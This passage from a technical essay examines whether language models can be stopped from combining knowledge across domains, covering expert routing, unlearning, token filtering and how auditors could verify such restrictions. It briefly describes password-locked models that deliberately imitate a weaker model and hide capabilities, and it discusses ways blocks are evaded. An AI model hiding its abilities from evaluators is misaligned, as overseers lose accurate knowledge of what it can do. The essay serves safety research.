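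Krishna Patel, working with Alec Radford, has used gradient routing to send medical knowledge to designated experts during pretraining. The results appear in *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, a Manifund funding proposal that gives less detail than a research paper would. After the medical experts were removed, a model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as a model trained with 250,000 times less compute. Its loss on other text rose by less than 0.02.

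The figure of 250,000 is far larger than anything in the studies of SGTM and GRAM, and it probably reflects more than missing medical knowledge. If the full model had trained on 25 billion tokens, a model of the same size with 250,000 times less compute would have trained on 100,000, about the length of a novel, which is too little to learn to write decent English. A model that had read everything except medicine would surely predict medical text much better, because so much of that text is ordinary language. Deleting the experts seems to have left the model unable to handle even the parts of medical text that require no medical knowledge. After Patel adjusted the model's output probabilities to suit medical text, the slowdown was still 62,500-fold.

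The relearning result is more informative. Restoring the model's performance on US medical licensing exam questions took about 500 million tokens of medical text, even though the fine-tuning could change every parameter. A model that was merely damaged would probably have recovered sooner. A comparison with a model that had never trained on medicine would show how much knowledge was left, but the proposal doesn't include one.

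Patel also reports that isolation improved with model size, and that labeling only some of the training data worked better than labeling all of it. She planned to test virology and nuclear topics, try stronger attacks, and check whether a user could restore the ability by putting medical knowledge in the prompt. She says that if the project fails, the most likely reason is incomplete isolation in these more complex fields.

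### Why gating does not block composition

Even if a developer solves all of these problems and confines knowledge of domain A to one expert and knowledge of domain B to another, the model can still get from a to c, because all the experts read from and write to the same residual stream.

Suppose a user asks what *a* eventually leads to. In layer 10, the router sends the token for *a* to expert A, which adds *b* to that token's vector. In layer 11, attention copies *b* to the next token. In layer 12, the router multiplies its table by a vector that now contains *b*, so expert B gets a high score and adds *c*. This works without expert A having access to expert B's knowledge, because expert B needs only *b* to produce *c*.

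The router makes this easier. It chooses experts using only the current vector, with no record of which experts the model has already used, and it is likely to choose B when that vector contains b. In a model with well-separated experts, completing the first half of a chain would therefore lead the router to the expert for the second half.

The model may still fail. The experiments on two-hop questions showed that models often fail to combine facts without writing out their reasoning, even when nothing keeps the facts apart. Expert B also has to recognize b in the form it receives, and it may have learned its fact from text that looked quite different. Written reasoning removes most of these difficulties, because the router can send the written word b to expert B as it would in any question about b.

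An operator could try to stop the chain by restricting which experts may work together. Forbidding A and B to process the same token in the same layer has no effect, because they never do so in this example. Forbidding them to process the same token even in different layers also fails, because b moves to another token before B uses it. The restriction has to apply across the entire text, including the prompt.

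A rule that broad works only if experts are almost never active on other subjects. Suppose each token in an answer about domain A has a 1% chance of going to expert B for reasons unrelated to domain B, independently of the other tokens. A 200-token answer would then have about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of never using expert B, so the rule would block about 87% of such answers. It would block almost every answer in the ordinary models that Wang, Xu and colleagues studied, where the same few experts serve nearly every domain.

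The operator could set a threshold and intervene only when the model uses both experts heavily. But a chain may need expert B for just one token, when the model looks up c, and a threshold high enough to allow ordinary answers could miss that. Switching B off for the whole conversation avoids false alarms but is as restrictive as turning off a module in GRAM.

A developer could also label every vector that contains expert A's output and keep those vectors away from expert B. But attention passes information from all earlier tokens to each later one, so within a few layers most of the later vectors would contain at least a trace of A's output, and B could not be allowed to process any of them. Giving each domain its own residual stream and attention layers would avoid this, but it would amount to building two separate models.

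Even if developers don't block joint use of experts from different domains, separating the experts could make such use easier to notice, as separate modules could. *EMO* suggests that developers look more closely when the active experts don't fit the task, such as when a model uses creative writing experts to answer a mathematics question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the experts used for the prompt can be a poor predictor of those used for the reply, so a monitor for joint use would have to track which experts are active at each token of the reply.

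## What separation costs in general ability

Two separate models, one for each domain, would share no residual stream, so neither could use facts stored in the other. But each would have to learn grammar, arithmetic and everything else that both domains require, and neither could answer a question that needs knowledge from both. Separating domains within one model risks milder versions of these losses.

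Separating two domains could weaken a model in three ways. It may get worse at everything, including subjects unrelated to either domain. It may get worse in adjacent fields, such as general biology when a developer isolates virology. And it may lose useful reasoning that combines the two domains, even if it still knows both well.

Most studies of separation measure average loss on text, which can reveal the first two costs. SGTM's penalty of about 6% on general topics and GRAM's scores with its modules off are such averages. The third cost barely changes them. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on connecting the two domains, and a block lowers the probability the model gives that token from 0.5 to 0.01. The loss on that token rises by ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.9, but the average rises by only 0.0004. Measuring the third cost requires questions that need a fact from each domain. The experiments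 with merged adapters used such questions, but the studies of SGTM and GRAM did not.

### Learning the same material twice

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, studied what a model loses when it fails to notice that two bodies of text have something in common. They produced an extreme case by copying the model's vocabulary. The original had *V* = 16,384 tokens. To write the same text in *c* different forms, they made *c* copies and renumbered the tokens:

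number in form *j* = *t* + *j* · *V*, for *j* from 0 to *c* − 1

If "apple" is token 500 in the first form, it is token 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. Howe and Wingate divided the training text evenly among the forms, and the model started with no information that these tokens mean the same thing. The grammar and facts are identical in every form, so a model could learn everything once if it learned to link the forms. Otherwise, it would have to learn English separately in each of the *c* forms, each time from 1/*c* of the text.

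They trained models with between 1.1 million and about 1 billion parameters on roughly 131 billion tokens. To measure how much more data models needed with multiple forms, they divided the number of steps a model took to reach a given loss by the number it took with a single form. This ratio grew with the number of forms. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many steps with eight forms as it did with one.

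Longer training did not make up the difference, because the models with more forms also stopped improving at a higher loss. Howe and Wingate attribute this to capacity, since several copies of the same knowledge take up room in the network. For a model with 15 million parameters, the final losses were:

| Forms | Extra loss compared with one form | Correct next token less likely by |
|---|---|---|
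| 2 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 27% |
| 8 | About 0.42 | About 34% |

The largest model did no better, with an extra loss of about 0.15 for two forms and roughly 0.4 for eight.

The loss in efficiency came from learning the same kind of structure again, not just from having a second vocabulary. The model learned English less efficiently when the second form contained Russian, but random tokens in place of the Russian had no such effect.

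The network had enough capacity for a shared solution, but ordinary training did not produce one. When matching tokens started with identical vectors, the model lost no performance. Howe and Wingate also took a model trained on one form and copied its token vectors to create the others. Restoring its performance then took only 2% of the original training steps.

They then added "translation" examples, which present the same passage in two forms. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but with two or four forms this did not reduce the extra loss. With eight forms it did, though the largest model needed half its data to be translations. A model can therefore convert text from one form to another while still storing much of what it knows about each form separately. This suits a developer who wants to prevent composition poorly, because separate storage uses up capacity and doesn't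 stop the model from carrying information in a prompt from one form to another.

These figures are close to a worst case because the forms share everything, whereas virology and cybersecurity share mainly ordinary language and general science. A design like GRAM learns that shared material once, in its core. DEMix has no such core, so it is more exposed to this loss. Howe and Wingate also ran most of their experiments only once and acknowledge that the effect may disappear in larger models.

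In another of their experiments, separation helped. They trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as both short biographies and questions with answers. A model trained only on the biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts in them. Adding the questions in the same vocabulary reduced this to 18.8%, because the two formats competed for space in the model and the questions crowded out the biographies. When each format had its own vocabulary, the model completed 51.5%. Practically no facts carried over from one vocabulary to the other, so the separation was effectively complete.

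### One fact in several places

Ordinary training also produces some separation, though not between domains. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model keeps each fact in one place and uses it for every kind of question. They asked about each of 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six ways, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false questions. They repeated the test on 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from early pretraining to the finished assistant.

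If the model had a single store, it should have been able to recall a fact it knew in one format in any other format it had generally mastered. It failed to do so in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this prediction. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%.

The researchers then searched four other models for the neurons and attention heads each needed to recall a particular fact in a particular format. In one test, on the official languages of countries, zeroing these parts reduced accuracy on the targeted questions by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

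This makes it harder to remove a link completely, because a developer who deletes "b leads to c" where the model uses it to answer open questions may leave it available for multiple choice. Written reasoning can also help the model get around the deletion. In a test on the locations of landmarks, deleting the parts for one format made the model lose 20% to 72% of its accuracy when it answered immediately, but only 12% to 30% when it reasoned in writing first. Deleting the parts for a different format reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned in writing, which suggests that written reasoning draws on several of the places where the knowledge is stored.

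Two of the formats were two-step questions, with the fact as either the first step or the second. Elhelo and colleagues scored how hard each format was to isolate, where 0 means a deletion destroys its target and harms nothing else. Facts used as a second step had the lowest score, 0.08, compared with 0.25 for judging statements. So a deletion can damage a model's ability to use a known fact in multi-step reasoning it doesn't write out, while leaving its direct recall of that fact mostly intact.

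That comes closer than most experiments to blocking joint use while keeping the knowledge. But it would presumably also weaken other chains that end with the same fact, so it does not block only a chosen pair of domains. It should also be easy to evade through written reasoning, because the deletion leaves intact the parts of the model used for direct questions. Elhelo and colleagues did not test two-step questions with written reasoning, and all their facts were simple and well known, so the results may not extend to skills or to obscure technical knowledge.

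### Damage to neighboring knowledge

Separating knowledge by unlearning it after training can also damage related knowledge. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* found that making a model forget that the capital of France is Paris also weakened its knowledge that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly. Many changes could make the model less likely to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is". It could forget the fact itself, but it could also stop understanding "capital" in such sentences, or stop expecting a noun after "is". Unlearning pushes the model toward all of these changes at once.

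A newer measurement, in *RepSelect* (2026), put the spillover between capitals at 84%, compared with only 7% to 10% for facts of another kind, such as that water contains hydrogen. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), the effect on translations of the original sentence was 54% as strong in German and 48% in Spanish, but only 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. Unlearning was therefore both too broad and too narrow, because it did more harm to the model's knowledge of Italy's capital in English than to its knowledge of France's capital in Portuguese.

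The progress report recommends preventing the damage instead of repairing it afterward. Its method, Disruption Masking, compares two gradients for every weight, one for forgetting the unwanted text and one for keeping the rest, and changes the weight only if both point in the same direction. Combined with training against simulated relearning, this outperformed an earlier method called TAR by 40%. However, Disruption Masking can protect only what the retain set represents.

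In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how far the damage spreads. They found the thousand Wikipedia articles most closely related to each of 584 topics in the WMDP biology test and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions. For influenza B, the nearest articles cover other influenza viruses, more distant ones cover subjects such as herd immunity, and those beyond about the 500th are unrelated.

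Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. All eight did the most damage near the target, and for most of them accuracy recovered with distance from it. TAR and another method, Gradient Difference, caused large losses at all distances. The two methods that were also tried on other model families produced nearly the same pattern there, so how far the damage spreads seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

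The unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about closely related topics. Unlearning can therefore damage neighboring knowledge and still leave much of the dangerous subject in place.

General benchmarks easily miss such damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) examined a model after RMU had removed hazardous biology from it. Its MMLU score had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%. But on 105 harmless questions built from keywords in the forget set, the average rating of its answers dropped from 7.8 to 4.5 out of 10, and 46% of the answers got the lowest rating. They also report a failure rate of 98.7%, but that comes from 75 questions that a program found by searching for failures, so the model would fail far less often for ordinary users.

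The model failed some harmless questions, including one about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. This looks like lost cross-domain reasoning, although the word "virology" alone may have triggered the failure. Ko and colleagues tried to repair a model treated with a different method by adding questions it had failed to its retain set. Its answers to those questions improved somewhat, but when they searched again, they found other questions it failed.

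Filtering training data can do less damage, especially if the filter removes tokens instead of whole documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, roughly half of the documents flagged by the word list were harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to keep a model from learning medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. One version of the filter replaced them with a placeholder, while another let the model read them but not learn to predict them.

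To compare this with document filtering, they trained models with 521 million parameters and removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filter left the models better at biology. The advantage was large at 1.8 billion parameters. The model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with over 7,000 times less compute, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering.

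On MMLU, the largest token-filtered models lost a little in biology and nothing noticeable in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. This is the best evidence that a developer can remove a whole field with little loss of general ability. However, it covers only the first two kinds of loss, and more aggressive filters reduced performance in all of these subjects. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about one and attempt questions about the other.

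### A harmless link with the same form

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, combined findings from two groups of medical papers that did not cite each other. Papers on fish oil reported that it makes blood less viscous. Papers on Raynaud's disease, in which blood flow to the fingers shuts down in the cold, reported that patients' blood is often unusually viscous. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients, a connection nobody had published.

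*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the general method, which has the same form as the a-b-c chain, with one link from each literature. Swanson used it again to connect magnesium with migraine. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a placebo-controlled trial of his first idea with 32 patients. Bekhuis notes that clinical researchers have independently confirmed much of Swanson's work.

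*Information discovery from complementary literatures* (Swanson, Smalheiser and Bookstein, 2001) also used literature searches to list viruses that someone might be able to develop as weapons, as a guide for defense and public health. Bekhuis includes this work among Swanson's discoveries, alongside fish oil and magnesium. A block on every link between separate literatures would prevent all of these discoveries. Allowing the fish oil finding while stopping the virus list would require a block based on what the conclusion is about.

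Statistics about the literature don't make that judgment much easier. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed concepts indirectly connected to Raynaud's disease and ranked them by how many intermediate concepts they shared with it. Fish oil ranked 1,025th. Magnesium ranked 166th on the list for migraine, and a more refined measure put both lower. Harmful links can be as inconspicuous as these valuable ones, so a developer could not pick out the dangerous pairs by counting connections.

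The third cost is also hard to estimate in advance, since a test built from known connections will miss the discoveries a block prevents. Before 1986, for example, a test of useful reasoning would not have included a question about fish oil and Raynaud's disease, because nobody knew the answer would be useful.

### Blocking only a few pairs

A developer needs to separate only certain pairs of domains. With 1,000 narrow domains there are 499,500 possible pairs, so forbidding ten would affect 0.002% of them. Most questions people ask a model involve none of the ten. If removing all of medicine does so little harm to other sciences, preventing a model from combining two specialized fields should do even less.

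The first two losses could be close to zero. A rule enforced outside the network, for example by a monitor for joint use, leaves the weights unchanged. The model learns shared material once, so the losses that Howe and Wingate measured do not arise, and ability in adjacent fields is unaffected. A token filter could also be narrow and remove only the sentences that connect two fields, although nobody seems to have tried this, and the model might make the connection anyway.

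This argument is convincing for general performance and adjacent fields. It is weaker for cross-domain reasoning, because useful combinations are not spread evenly over the half a million pairs. Fields that are dangerous to combine are often ones that specialists, such as vaccine researchers, have good reason to combine, so those ten pairs could account for much more than 0.002% of the benefit. Even then, only a fairly small group of people would lose that benefit, and a developer could give some of them access to an unrestricted model.

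The small loss of general ability also depends on both domains being narrow. A rule against combining virology with ordinary chemistry would interfere with answering most serious questions about viruses, so it would reduce general ability nearly as much as removing virology altogether.

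## How a restriction on combining knowledge could be verified

A developer who says that a model can't combine virology with cybersecurity may mean one of three things. The model may know nothing about one of the fields (absence). It may keep that knowledge only in a module that the operator can switch off (confinement). Or it may know both fields, with both switched on, and still be unable to use them together (non-combination). Each claim needs its own test, because a model that fails every question requiring both fields could fit any of the three, or could just be bad at such questions.

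### Testing for absence

The simplest test is to question the model about the subject or measure its loss on text about that subject. A high loss shows that the model predicts the text badly, but not why. For example, the models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* imitate a weaker model unless they are given a password, so a test without the password measures only that imitation.

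*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a stricter test. After a model has supposedly forgotten a set of unrelated facts, the tester fine-tunes it on some of them and asks about the others. Learning the year of one event shouldn't help a model give the year of another unless it still knew the second year and the fine-tuning undid a general habit of withholding such answers.

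They define removal with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If *Y* is the answer to a question, θ the model's original weights and *U* the unlearning procedure, then *U* has removed the answer only if

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost that fact, its weights would be the same even if the year had been 1949.

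Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then fine-tuned it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Its accuracy on facts from pretraining returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge. (The ratio slightly overstates how much survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, 88% of that would be about 70%, or 83% of the original margin over guessing.)

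Two controls make this result convincing. In one, a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% after fine-tuning on some of them, so the fine-tuning revealed little about the rest. In the other, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays using only the lower half of its layers, then trained the upper half to withhold them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 83%. An auditor needs a similar check, because failing to find hidden knowledge is weak evidence that there is none unless the same method can find knowledge known to be hidden. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compares elicitation techniques in this way, on models with deliberately hidden capabilities.

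Passing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. If the facts are hidden in different places in the model, uncovering some may leave the others hidden. The test also requires facts that nobody could infer from one another, so it can't measure a capability such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

Another approach is to measure how little training is needed to bring out a capability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred parameters can't store much knowledge of a subject, so most of the ability must already have been in the model.

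Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model learns from fine-tuning:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − *L*ₜₑₛₜ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L*ₜₑₛₜ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models start at chance on four-choice questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits. The first model's loss stays at 2 bits for five examples and then drops to 0.2, so its EDL is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 900 bits. Both had the same loss before training, but the first probably already had the capability. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable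 level.

A low figure may mean only that the model was ready to learn the skill, not that it had hidden knowledge. Marosi and Antal's chemistry model needed only two training steps to learn a skill that had been left out of its training data. An auditor can tell the two apart by giving the same fine-tuning to a model trained on filtered data, as Shilov and colleagues did in their relearning tests. The distinction may not matter much for a model whose weights anyone can download, since a capability that takes two steps to learn is practically available.

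### Testing for confinement

To show that knowledge is confined to a module, an auditor has to switch the module off and repeat the test for absence on the rest of the network, using more fine-tuning than Roland and colleagues used on GRAM. If a model has several modules, the auditor has to switch off each one separately, because knowledge of virology, for example, may have leaked into the cybersecurity module.

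Cloud and colleagues used a more direct check for the image network that they trained to keep the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its 32-number encoding and 5 to 9 in the other. They trained two additional decoders, which they call "certificates", to redraw all ten digits from one half each, without changing the encoding. The certificate for the second half could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for any digit from 0 to 4. The main decoder, which receives both halves, could redraw every digit, so the information about 0 to 4 had to be in the first half.

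A certificate shows only that one decoder failed to find the information, and a larger one might succeed. It also covers only what the network computes for a given input, not everything its weights could produce. Deeb and Roger note that similar detectors, called probes, find little in models treated with the unlearning method RMU, although carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge. A certificate can therefore supplement fine-tuning but not replace it.

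Checking a method for locating knowledge in a network is also hard. Researchers often compare one such method with another, which shows only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing where the knowledge is stored. They further trained two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups, three whose details the models should lose and three whose details they should keep. They assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, and the text about a group could change only that group's weights.

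They then applied unlearning methods and scored how well the changes matched the right location. The score is the probability that a random weight from the right set shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When the smaller model had to forget email addresses, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, even though it made the model much less likely to give the addresses. A simple method given the right location scored 0.915.

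Precise changes also lasted better. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on details of other invented people, then asked up to 200 times for each forgotten address. The method that was given the information's location in the model leaked the fewest addresses. But for phone and driver's license numbers, the best existing method was equally resistant, so imprecise unlearning does not always leak more.

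An auditor could use LACUNA to check whether a tool for locating knowledge works before relying on it elsewhere. However, LACUNA tests unlearning rather than switchable modules, and an ordinary model is unlikely to store facts in randomly scattered weights. Boglioni and colleagues also trained a classifier to look for traces of the masks in the weights, and it did barely better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.485, compared with 0.438). So an auditor with only the finished weights probably can't tell where training was allowed to store a subject.

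### The closest existing test of non-combination

Nobody appears to have published a test of a model that was deliberately prevented from combining two things it knows. The closest work measures how well unrestricted models combine knowledge from different sources.

*Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a second network reads a document and immediately generates an adapter from it. A fact can come from the original model (Qwen3-8B), the adapter or the prompt. Each test question required chaining two facts from different sources, and the model had to give only the final answer, without written reasoning.

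The researchers suspected that some right answers came from a shortcut. If a question asks where somebody's spouse lives, and the model has been given only one fact about where anybody lives, it can answer without identifying the spouse. They therefore repeated the test with a second chain of facts that had the same relations but different people and places.

| First fact from | Second fact from | Right answers, one chain | Right answers, two chains |
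|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Prompt | 80% | 81% |
| Prompt | Original model | 83% | 63% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96% | 2% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55% | 15% |
| Original model | Adapter | 3% | 1% |
| Adapter | Original model | 0.3% | 1% |

The combination of adapter and prompt would have looked like the best of the six without the second chain, but it hardly ever succeeded once that chain was added. The shortcut doesn't fully explain the drop. A model that relied on it should have given each chain's final answer about half the time, but 88% of the answers matched nothing in either chain, so the second chain seems to have confused the model as well as exposing the shortcut. Exact scoring can also create failures. In the three-step version of the test, some answers marked wrong were almost the right invented name.

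It would be premature for a developer to treat the adapter's weakness at combining facts as a block, because fine-tuning might remove it. In the merged adapters that Chen, Hoang and colleagues studied, training on two-step examples about other people overcame a similar weakness, but only if the examples included the intermediate step. Accuracy stayed at 11.8% or less without it, so an auditor who had tried only examples without that step would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning couldn't restore the ability to combine facts.

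### Designing a proper test

A test of the restriction could use invented facts about dyes. One domain records which dye each plant yields, and another records the only kind of cloth each dye holds on. The developer tries to stop the model from working out which cloth suits the dye from a given plant. A third domain records which town buys each dye, and the model should still be able to work out where to sell the dye from a given plant. The forbidden and permitted questions then have the same form and depend on the same intermediate fact, which is the dye the plant yields.

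The facts should go into the model's original training data. Deeb and Roger found that two of their three unlearning methods seemed much more thorough on facts the model had learned through fine-tuning, so facts added late could make a block look stronger than it is. No document should mention both a plant and a cloth, but each fact should appear in many wordings and in combination with other facts from its own domain. Models often fail to chain a fact with others if they have only seen it on its own.

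The developer then trains a comparison model on the same data without the restriction. This model has to do well on the questions about plants and cloths. If it fails them too, as the models did in Balesni and colleagues' main experiment, the auditor can't tell from the test whether the restriction works. The auditor should count only chains whose individual facts the model can recall, and ask each question both with and without written reasoning.

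| Measurement | Result if the block works | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Plants alone, cloths alone | Same as the comparison model | The restriction removed knowledge |
| Plants and cloths, immediate answer | Near chance | The model combines the facts silently |
| Plants and cloths, written reasoning | Near chance | The block stops only silent combination |
| Plants and towns | Same as the comparison model | The restriction weakened reasoning in general |
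| Plants and cloths after fine-tuning | Near chance | The restriction suppressed the ability without removing it |

The developer could rule out guesses based on the names by training a second pair of models on data that assigns the cloths to different dyes, so that the right answer for one pair is wrong for the other. Parallel chains in the questions, which Zheng and colleagues included, would catch other shortcuts.

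To repeat the test after fine-tuning, the auditor can adapt Deeb and Roger's method by training the model on some of the forbidden chains, with the steps written out, and testing it on others. The auditor should also give the same training to a model that never learned the cloth facts, to check that the training doesn't give away the answers. One round of fine-tuning isn't enough. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had designed to resist fine-tuning, and after trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

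Even a perfect score would not show that the block protects anyone, because a user can ask two separate questions and combine the answers. The test therefore also needs to include longer chains and have people or AI agents try to reach the forbidden answer over many separate conversations. If they succeed as often with the restricted model as with the comparison model, the block has no practical value, even though it works inside the network.

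### How much a test can cover

Twenty domains make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. For each combination, the auditor has to ask enough questions to notice if the model occasionally succeeds. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent questions, the chance that it never does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a result of no successes:

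*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 questions, the bound is 0.0099, or about 1%. Asking 300 questions about each pair takes 57,000 questions, and asking 300 about each triple takes another 342,000. Testing with and without written reasoning, before and after fine-tuning, multiplies both figures by four. Lowering the bound to 0.1% multiplies them by ten.

The 95% confidence applies to one pair at a time. If the model's true success rate were 1% on every pair, about nine of the 190 pairs would still show no successes in 300 questions. To be 95% confident about all the pairs at once, the auditor needs about 820 questions for each, or about 156,000 in total.

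A success rate of 1% can also be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. In 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 95%, although the attacker would still have to recognize the right answer.

These bounds hold only for questions drawn in the same way as those in the test. Testing 300 wordings of one question doesn't give 300 independent trials, because a model that fails one will probably fail most of the others. An attacker also doesn't choose questions at random, and may find a type that the test didn't include. The questions need to be open-ended, since a model that guesses among four options will succeed about a quarter of the time.

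### Combinations nobody has thought of

Testers can only write a question about a harmful combination if they know the combination and its result. Barez and colleagues recommend checking how a model's remaining knowledge could recombine into a harmful capability, but they say that finding reliable methods for this is an open problem. Testing random combinations hardly helps, because two domains with 10,000 facts each form 100 million pairs with one fact from each domain. A set of 300 questions would cover three in every million.

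Invented facts can partly get around this if the restriction applies to whole domains. A rule against turning on two modules together works the same way whatever the modules contain. If the model never combines invented plant facts in one module with invented cloth facts in the other, that is some evidence that it won't combine real facts in the same modules, including dangerous pairs that nobody has noticed. But this holds only to the extent that the real facts are confined to those modules. The developer can label every invented fact correctly, but real virology also appears in textbooks, news reports and unlabeled web pages, and some of it ends up in the shared core.

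If the restriction instead targets particular conclusions, passing a test on invented facts is almost no evidence that it would block dangers nobody has identified. A filter that recognizes a thousand forbidden answers may block all of them in a test and still let through a dangerous answer that isn't on its list.

### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can test how it behaves, but can't tell whether knowledge is missing or just hidden. Testing whether it is missing requires fine-tuning the model, so the auditor needs either the weights or a way to run training on the developer's computers. Running the training there avoids handing over a copy of a model that may contain a dangerous module.

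The auditor also has to control each module separately. Twenty modules have 2²⁰ possible settings, or just over a million, which is too many to test individually. If the operator promises never to turn on more than two modules at once, there are only 211 settings: one with every module off, 20 with a single module on and 190 with a pair on.

The auditor can't tell from the finished weights where training stored a subject, so they also need the training records, including the data labels and the rules that determined which parameters each document could change. The comparison model and the invented facts have to be ready before training begins, so an auditor who arrives afterward can't run the full test. The auditor could give the developer thousands of invented facts and later test the model on a secret sample, so that the developer can't train it to fail only the test questions.

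The results apply only to the weights and settings the auditor examined. If the developer fine-tunes the model again before release, the auditor has to repeat at least part of the work.

Finally, the auditor has to test whatever decides which modules are on, because results from tests with a module off don't apply if an attacker can turn it on. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that protects personal data by choosing between adapters according to a key in the prompt. Only the router enforces this protection. No other word in the model's vocabulary could replace the key, but the paper leaves open whether an attacker could get past the router by adapting to its responses, asking questions over several turns or working out the key from the model's behavior.
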